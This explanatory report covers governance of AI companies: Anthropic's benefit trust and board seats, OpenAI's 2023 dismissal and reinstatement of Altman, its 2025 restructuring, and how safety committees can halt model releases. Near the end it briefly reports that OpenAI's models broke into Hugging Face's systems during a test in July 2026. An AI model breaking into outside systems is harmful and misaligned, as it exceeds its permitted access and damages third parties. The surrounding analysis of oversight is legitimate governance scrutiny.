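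For those five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only half of it. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so management would have won a dispute that split the board evenly between the two groups.

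No such dispute has become public, and a suitable director may have been hard to find, because the people best able to judge an AI company often work for its customers, suppliers or rivals. But during this period Anthropic prepared its listing and asked stockholders to approve the founders' special share, so a working majority would have been useful to the trustees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the trustees left the seat empty because they trusted the founders, because the search was slow, or because they did not think it mattered.

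The trustees themselves have changed almost completely. Only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, remains from the original five:

| Date | Trustees |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Shah, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson |
| October 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Richard Fontaine |
| Late October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs |

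Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined on July 9, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he filled one of two vacancies. The other was still open when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

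The table omits Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who joined and left the trust between its last two rows. Anthropic said he would bring experience of law and international affairs. In August 2026 he left the trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might later want to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if he owns no shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar treated the company gently in the hope of a job. Christiano instead joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, according to Stokel-Walker.

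Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. None of the four trustees in office in late October 2026 had built a career in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports his view. A former central banker may be very good at recognising an institution that is taking too much risk. But he will probably need help to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, and most of the people who could help are employed by AI companies.

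### An unpublished agreement

Critics have complained for years that outsiders can't check what the trust is able to do. The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised that possibility because Anthropic had not published the trust's detailed terms or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It noted that the agreement could easily leave the trustees powerless in practice even if its drafters meant no harm. Its main concern was narrower: anyone who read the agreement would see at once that the trust had no real power.

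The trust agreement sets out how the trustees must act and how others can change the trust. A separate voting agreement, to which the trust seems to be a party, might restrict which directors the trust can elect. Neither document was public on October 7, 2026, when loops examined the company's charter. loops suggested that the listing might lead to their release, but wanted Anthropic to publish both without waiting for it, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models.

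The prospectus answered some of the critics' questions by giving the trustees' terms, explaining how they choose new trustees, and confirming that the trust elects four directors. It also revealed limits on the trust that Anthropic's 2023 announcement had not mentioned, such as the special rule for one seat. These omissions are a reason to take the complaint about secrecy seriously. A reader of the announcement would have expected the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board, and would have had no reason to suspect that employees might be able to block one of its choices.

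### The failsafe

Anthropic called the trust an experiment from the start and said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to other companies. It expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the stockholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats, because the company would have more experience with the structure and more would depend on it.

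In 2023, Anthropic did not disclose what percentages of stock were needed to override the trust, so outsiders could not tell how secure it was. If two-thirds had been enough, a few large investors and the founders might have been able to override it together. loops found no provision in the pre-listing charter that let stockholders do this. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so loops concluded that the override provision must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

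The reported threshold for abolishing the trust is now 85% of ordinary stockholders. According to 凤凰网, the trust will continue after the founders' control has ended until that many vote to abolish it, or until it decides to step aside with the board's approval. It is less clear whether the same threshold applies while the founders still have their special share. Even if that share counted in the vote, its 50.1% would fall far short of 85%, and anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block abolition.

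At that level the failsafe seems easy to defend. Trustees elect their own successors, so if they became incompetent or fell under the influence of a government or a rival, nobody else could replace them. Fried and Reiter's account of Ben & Jerry's shows how much harm critics think such guardians can do. A company trying something new should have a way to undo it, and 85% of a listed company's stockholders will rarely agree on anything the trustees and their supporters strongly oppose. A fairer criticism is that stockholders are an odd group to hold this power alone. If the trustees blocked a very profitable model for good reasons, investors would have the strongest motive to abolish the trust, and the people it had protected would have no vote.

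In practice, the designated seat limits the trust much more than the stockholders' power to end it. Ending the trust takes 85% of the stockholders, but a nominating committee and a few thousand employees may be enough to deny it a board majority.

### The founders' influence

Some influence was unavoidable, because somebody had to choose the first trustees. Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the founders' role in that choice could help preserve the company's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The direct link has weakened since then, because the trustees chose their own replacements. But a group that picks its own members tends to pick people who get on with the existing ones, and Anthropic's president publicly praised both Bernanke and Stubbs when they joined.

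The Class F share, which gives the co-founders control, is a more serious matter. KSL reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The argument for this arrangement is that the trust elects only four directors, so without the founders' share, investors would elect the other three and could pass stockholder proposals demanding higher profits. The founders left OpenAI to start a company meant to take safety more seriously, and they may well protect that aim better than the average shareholder would.

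That defence assumes that the danger comes from investors. The trust was also supposed to help in other cases, including one where the founders come to believe they must release a risky model to keep up with rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. If the trustees disagree with that policy, they will face founders who hold three seats outright, have one of their own on the nominating committee, and employ everyone who would vote on the fourth seat.

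## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive

Anthropic's trustees have never openly opposed the founders, so nobody knows how such a fight would end. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They had the power to do this directly, which Anthropic's trustees do not, but they agreed to reinstate him four days later.

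### A company its investors did not control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the stated purpose of developing AI that would benefit the public. Its board later concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for the work. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could offer stakes to investors and employees. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

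Until a stake reached the cap, its owner gained from every extra dollar of profit, just as an ordinary stockholder would, so the cap restrained investors less than it might seem to.

The rules on control were much stricter. The nonprofit controlled the partnership through a company it owned, and everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the mission came before their returns. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) recount in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that Microsoft held 49% of a subsidiary whose operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The directors owed their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, so they could fulfill that duty even if their decision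 lost investors a great deal of money.

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three did not work there and held no equity in it. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Those three needed one of the executives to vote with them to form a majority, and Sutskever did. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. Vacant seats therefore determined who had a majority at OpenAI, and they could do the same at Anthropic.

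### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email. He did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

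On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said in a public statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's ability to do its job, but they gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and said Brockman would stay as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed, according to The Information.

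Over the weekend the directors briefly discussed with Anthropic merging the two companies under Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended over practical obstacles that he could not describe. He also recalled OpenAI's executives telling the board at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

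By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought both men back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had "positions for all OpenAI employees" at a new subsidiary (SBS, *OpenAI is in crisis*). About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at the end of the day at 747 out of 770, or 97%. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, leaving three directors opposed to the letter's demands.

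Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If employees had been the only sellers and had split $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. On Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. It closed early the next year at the $86 billion valuation, according to Gulf News.

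Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and the new board promised an independent review. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee."

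### What the directors could not command

No court overturned the vote, and the three remaining directors could have refused to resign and kept full legal control of OpenAI. But if everyone who signed the letter had quit, the directors would have controlled a company with 23 employees. Those who quit would have worked for Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power.

An overseer needs legal power, independence, information and backing, and the directors clearly had legal power. They were also mostly independent, since three of the four who voted for the dismissal had no equity. The fourth, Sutskever, had a stake that he estimated at about $7 billion when he testified at a 2026 trial. A lawyer asked whether he had been afraid, on the Saturday after the vote, of losing it, and he answered that he was not concerned.

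The board had been short of information for years. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had withheld information and sometimes lied, and that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She said at the trial that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). ChatGPT may have seemed less important before its release than afterwards, since developers already had access to the underlying model. The directors also knew too little about their staff. Sutskever had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

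So a lack of information contributed to the collapse of the board's backing, and that collapse defeated it. Microsoft's offer made this much worse. If OpenAI had fallen apart, the same engineers would have carried on building similar models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them, whereas a board that lets a company fall apart normally at least stops the company's work. This is the problem of the rival who would release anyway, and it makes Toner's reported answer to the executives hard to defend in the circumstances. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme situations in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that this was definitely not one of them.

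### The review and the testimony

The new board put Taylor and Summers in charge of the review, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

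Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary implies, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety. In the 2024 interview, Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Much more evidence came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the charity's mission. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but its verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss him. Toner testified that there had been no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Newsday (2026) reported. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).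 In recorded testimony, Murati similarly described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He attributed some of the conflict to misunderstandings and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal."

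Toner and McCauley had a reason to defend a decision that led to them losing their seats. But Sutskever held billions of dollars in OpenAI when he confirmed in court that he had written the memo, so he had a financial reason to play it down. Unlike the outside directors, he and Murati had also watched Altman work every day. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the board had a real problem with its chief executive, though it does not prove every accusation in the memo.

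### A bad decision, a bad explanation or a hopeless position

One reading of the episode is that the directors made a poor decision and the staff rightly reversed it. The best evidence is how the directors made it. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He also had not checked Murati's stories with the people involved. One story concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. At the time he had thought he knew Altman's position on it, but he had heard it only second-hand. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

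These are serious faults, but a board can reach the right decision by a bad process. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. The reversal is weak evidence that the directors were wrong, because the employees who demanded it hadn't seen what the directors had seen. Taylor and Summers endorsed it after the review, but they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Sutskever's own change of mind doesn't settle whether the directors were wrong either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), he wrote on the Monday of the letter that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it, but that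 doesn't mean he had decided Altman had been honest.

Another possibility is that the directors had a good case and failed to make it. They gave employees a short accusation with no examples. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning staff to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Murati could have told employees that her own complaints had helped persuade the board, but Toner said in her deposition that Murati did not want to. Toner thought Murati was waiting to find out which side would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind," as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Staff instead saw Murati, the board's first choice of successor, sign the letter against the board.

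This explanation fits the evidence well. WilmerHale found that the board had given key stakeholders no advance notice, and Altman complained that it offered him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Fewer people would probably have signed if Murati had defended the decision on the first day. But the directors may have had good reasons for keeping quiet, since publishing the memo would have exposed people who had complained in confidence. A better explanation also would not have removed the employees' financial interest in bringing Altman back.

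The third reading is that no explanation would have been enough, because nonprofit control cannot survive pressure from investors and staff. Toner and McCauley came to believe this, writing in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives," according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern itself* (2024). Aprill and colleagues write that the employees' letter might have meant more if the signatories had not been hoping to profit from OpenAI's valuation. They think Altman had gained so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board."

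The investors had strong reasons to want Altman back at OpenAI. Venture capital firms could have backed a new company of his but not a team inside Microsoft, and their existing stakes in OpenAI might have become worthless. A journalist at Fortune (2023) understood that one of these firms had helped draft the employees' petition, though no other account confirms this. Microsoft's role is also disputed. Wang reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return and said he had wanted to stabilise OpenAI, while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. A lawyer for Musk called Nadella "instrumental" in the reinstatement. Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat believable, so the company didn't need to demand anything.

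One case is not enough to establish that nonprofit control cannot survive. Loyalty to Altman, distrust of a silent board and the pending share sale all gave employees reasons to sign, so nobody can tell how many would have signed for the money alone. The case better supports the narrower conclusion that a board will struggle to remove a chief executive whom the staff want to keep if one rich company is ready to hire all of them. Without Microsoft's offer, 747 people would have had to find jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company, and the directors would have had more time to make their case.

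## How OpenAI's nonprofit control was renegotiated in 2025

The fight over Altman's dismissal changed who sat on OpenAI's board, but the nonprofit still controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended this control. In October 2025 it finished restructuring under a different plan, negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept the power to choose directors, gave up most of its say in running the business, and received a stake worth about $130 billion.

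### Why OpenAI wanted a new structure

OpenAI lost $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, according to figures cited by Lévesque (2026) in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, and needed investors to cover the gap. Capped returns made its shares harder to sell because they limited investors' gains but not their losses. OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract and keep staff, and that every shareholder now owns the same type of traditional stock. The new structure also left the company free to go public and make deals with new partners, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*.

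This explains why OpenAI ended the profit caps better than why it tried to end nonprofit control. It could have dropped the caps and left the nonprofit in charge, which is roughly what it eventually did. But investors had seen in 2023 that a board with no duty to them could suddenly put their money at risk, and they may have wanted protection from that too.

### The plan of December 2024

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would have hired its own staff and done charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have owned shares in the company, but with only a minority stockholder's votes. In January 2025, press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. That would have been about 19% of the company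 at its latest valuation of $157 billion, or about 9% at the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money.

The plan would also have left the attorneys general with little power over the business, because the charity they oversee would not have controlled it. If the company had ignored its mission, only its stockholders could have sued it.

In April 2025, the group Not For Private Gain opposed the plan in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its members include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from two advocacy organisations. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, pressed California to intervene. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation,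 and under state law she represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. In this case, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit while Elon Musk was trying to buy the company. Nobody can take over a company by buying its shares if a charity appoints the whole board. Both explanations could be true, but directors who kept nonprofit control to block a bidder may be less willing to use it against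 their own executives.

OpenAI also made clear in May that the profit caps would go.

### What the Foundation received

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

The nonprofit's warrant pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years, or about 16.6% a year on average. The nonprofit's original stake implied a company value of $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't value it.

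The Foundation's existing shares seem more likely than its warrant to give it a reason to prefer speed over caution, although Not For Private Gain raises this concern about the warrant. Delaying a model by three months in 2027 would probably make little difference to the share price in 2040, but it could immediately lower the value of the existing shares.

In exchange, the Foundation gave up its right to everything investors earned above their caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the caps together came to $2 trillion, and that the nonprofit's old stake was 2%, as a 2023 press report put it:

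| Total paid to all holders over time | Nonprofit's share on the old terms | Foundation's share on the new terms, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2.65 trillion | $690 billion | $690 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8.04 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If V is the total paid out and C is the sum of the caps, then once V passes C the old terms pay the nonprofit 2% of C plus everything above C. They are better for it once

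0.02 × C + (V − C) > 0.26 × V,

which happens when V is more than about 1.32 times C. This assumes that every investor reaches the cap at the same time and that new investors don't dilute the Foundation's 26%. The trade made the charity much richer if OpenAI becomes a very successful company of a familiar kind. It probably made the charity poorer if OpenAI captures an enormous share of the world's income, which is the case the caps were for. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the latest caps, so Not For Private Gain could not work out where the line between the two falls.

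### How the Class N stock works

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special security called Class N common stock. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar for EyesOnOpenAI, points out that Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% equity stake. The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

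Other stockholders can also remove directors, but only with difficulty. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter lets a two-thirds stockholder vote remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must support it for it to pass. The Foundation, not the other stockholders, then appoints the replacements.

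Selling its ordinary shares would slightly weaken the Foundation's control, even if it kept its separate Class N stock. It could no longer vote against a director's dismissal, so the other stockholders could remove directors with a two-thirds majority.

### The terms California obtained

OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the nonprofit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from its earlier years. OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the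 company.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax filing. This does not appear to breach the memorandum, which protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the summary on a tax form. Not For Private Gain, which has readily criticised OpenAI elsewhere, rates it as complying with this term.

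Under the most unusual term, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against stockholders' interests. In the earlier example of a risky release worth $20 billion, OpenAI's directors could not treat the $20 billion as a reason to go ahead.

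Directors who wanted the release could still argue that the mission needs the money because OpenAI can't make AGI safe if it falls behind its rivals. The rule does not obviously exclude this argument. The rule's scope is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security." Releasing a dangerous model must count, but a military contract or a campaign against a safety law might not. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the same undefined category and can halt a release.

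Outside that category, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for only a few kinds of change. It needs approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or a material part of its assets, or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create new shares that can vote on directors, and it can't amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly hurt the Class N holder. The list doesn't include budgets, prices, hiring or ordinary contracts.

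OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free access to the staff, research and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This term could matter a great deal because the directors who dismissed Altman had struggled to find out what was happening in the company. The Foundation could, for example, have the company's engineers explain a safety test.

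The memorandum also requires some independence from OpenAI Group's board and some public reporting. The safety committee's chair may not sit on that board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director had to be off it too. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps teach. OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. Its senior executives must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to do so twice a year.

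The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same notice. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, but he can use the notice period to read the documents, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and decide whether to go to court.

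This notice matters because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N stock whenever it chooses, which would end the approval rights. An outside investor can't take the Foundation's power away, so the decision rests with the board, most of whose members are also directors of the company. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get 21 days' notice.

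### What Delaware added

In Delaware, Jennings obtained almost the same commitments in a separate document, a Statement of No Objection. Her office hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyse the deal. In California's memorandum, Bonta relies on OpenAI's representations, including that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could also enforce the agreement, so OpenAI would have to satisfy two officials, elected by different voters, before it could safely loosen the terms. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public.

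### Before and after

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the business | Nonprofit in control | No role | Approval of safety and security decisions and a few major changes |
| Choosing directors | Nonprofit in control | A minority stockholder's votes | Foundation appoints all of them |
| If profit and mission conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them at best | Mission alone on safety and security, balance on the rest |
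| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, by a 2023 report | About 9–19%, by press reports | 26% and a warrant |
| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | None | None, as the caps no longer exist |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond its other powers |

The change in the last row affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all. According to Not For Private Gain, the restructuring ended the exclusion.

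### A loss for the charity or a rescue

OpenAI calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and says its nonprofit board approved the terms unanimously after independent financial advice. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions his office secured would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized." Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security."

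Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission, and later called it "a major loss for the public." The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by another group of critics a year after the deal, argues that it was never realistic to expect two boards with almost the same members to put the mission ahead of profit. Lévesque is sceptical of every structure in the industry and concludes that the leading AI companies all choose money over mission when the two conflict.

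Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the settlement with. The attorneys general compare it with the plan they stopped, and by that standard the nonprofit did well. Critics compare it with what the nonprofit already had. It gained a much bigger ordinary stake, but lost its authority over most business decisions, its claim to the largest profits and its special role in governing AGI. Fortune overstates the loss when it writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control," because others own 74% of the equity but the nonprofit still appoints the whole board.

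The critics have the better argument about control. The nonprofit could once have ordered OpenAI to spend less on computing power or turn down a lucrative partner. Now, unless the matter counts as safety, it has to persuade or replace directors who must weigh investors' returns. The critics' case about money is weaker than they suggest, because the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps might never have paid anything. OpenAI could show whether the trade was fair by publishing the terms of the caps and the size of the warrant.

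### What OpenAI had delivered by December 2026

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked whether OpenAI was complying with each term of the deal. It rated the company compliant on the Class N stock, the mission and the charter, and "potentially noncompliant" on three others: safety decisions based only on the mission, resources for the Foundation, and a majority of independent directors. Its doubts about safety decisions came largely from an incident that July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The group had opposed the deal, and it often had to presume compliance because there was no public information about a term.

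OpenAI met one deadline about seven weeks early when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9. He became the second director to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

OpenAI had published no annual report by early September, and it does not appear to have published one by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it is not yet late, though the natural reading is that one was due by the end of October 2026. Without a report, there is no official account of how the directors interpret "safety and security," how those on both boards handle their conflicting duties, or what help the Foundation gets from the company.

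The Foundation has also been slow to use its wealth. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of the value of its stake. Under the stricter rules for private foundations, it would have to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. Few new organisations could spend $10 billion well in their first year, and selling that much stock in an unlisted company takes time. But Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and a charity that shares his forecast has little reason to save its money.

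Bonta's office has become less friendly since it accepted the deal. In November 2026 it sued both OpenAI Group and the Foundation, the charity that was supposed to oversee the company, over the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

### Whether the Foundation's rights would survive a listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, becoming the third large AI company to prepare to go public (AP, 2026). In September, Altman said the company would not go public that year because he wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026).

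California's memorandum does not end the Foundation's rights when the company goes public. The rights last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to weaken them. They would therefore disappear at a listing only if the Foundation's directors agreed. Banks and large investors might ask the directors to agree, arguing that the shares would sell for more without a charity in control. To keep the rights, the directors would have to turn down a higher price for stock that makes up nearly all of the charity's wealth.

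A listing could also weaken the Foundation's rights without changing any document. If new shares reduced its stake from 26% to 20%, the proportion of other stockholders needed to dismiss a director despite the Foundation's opposition would fall from about 90% to 83%.

The safety committee's approval right is harder to assess because it rests on an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this contract and the Class N powers would remain in force after a listing. Bracy and Aguilar want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause or put conditions on the listing until OpenAI discloses the risks of its structure. They note that the commission has instead proposed to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies that go public. Anthropic's prospectus revealed limits on its trust that the company had not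 announced, and OpenAI's may contain similar surprises.

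## Stopping a release: what overseers know, and what they have done

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, but its members first have to find out that a model is dangerous, and they get most of their information about the models from the company. The committee's chair has described under oath how it has used this power. An incident in July 2026 showed how slowly a serious warning can move through the company.

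### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

Staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, recommends safeguards. Altman or a delegate approves or rejects the recommendation. Everyone involved up to this point works for OpenAI. The SSC oversees the decision and can require more safeguards or stop the release.

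Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI writes those thresholds, so a committee that could only enforce the company's rules would lose power whenever the company relaxed them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has already released to outsiders. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older framework, partly because it leaves out a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. The older framework stayed in force.

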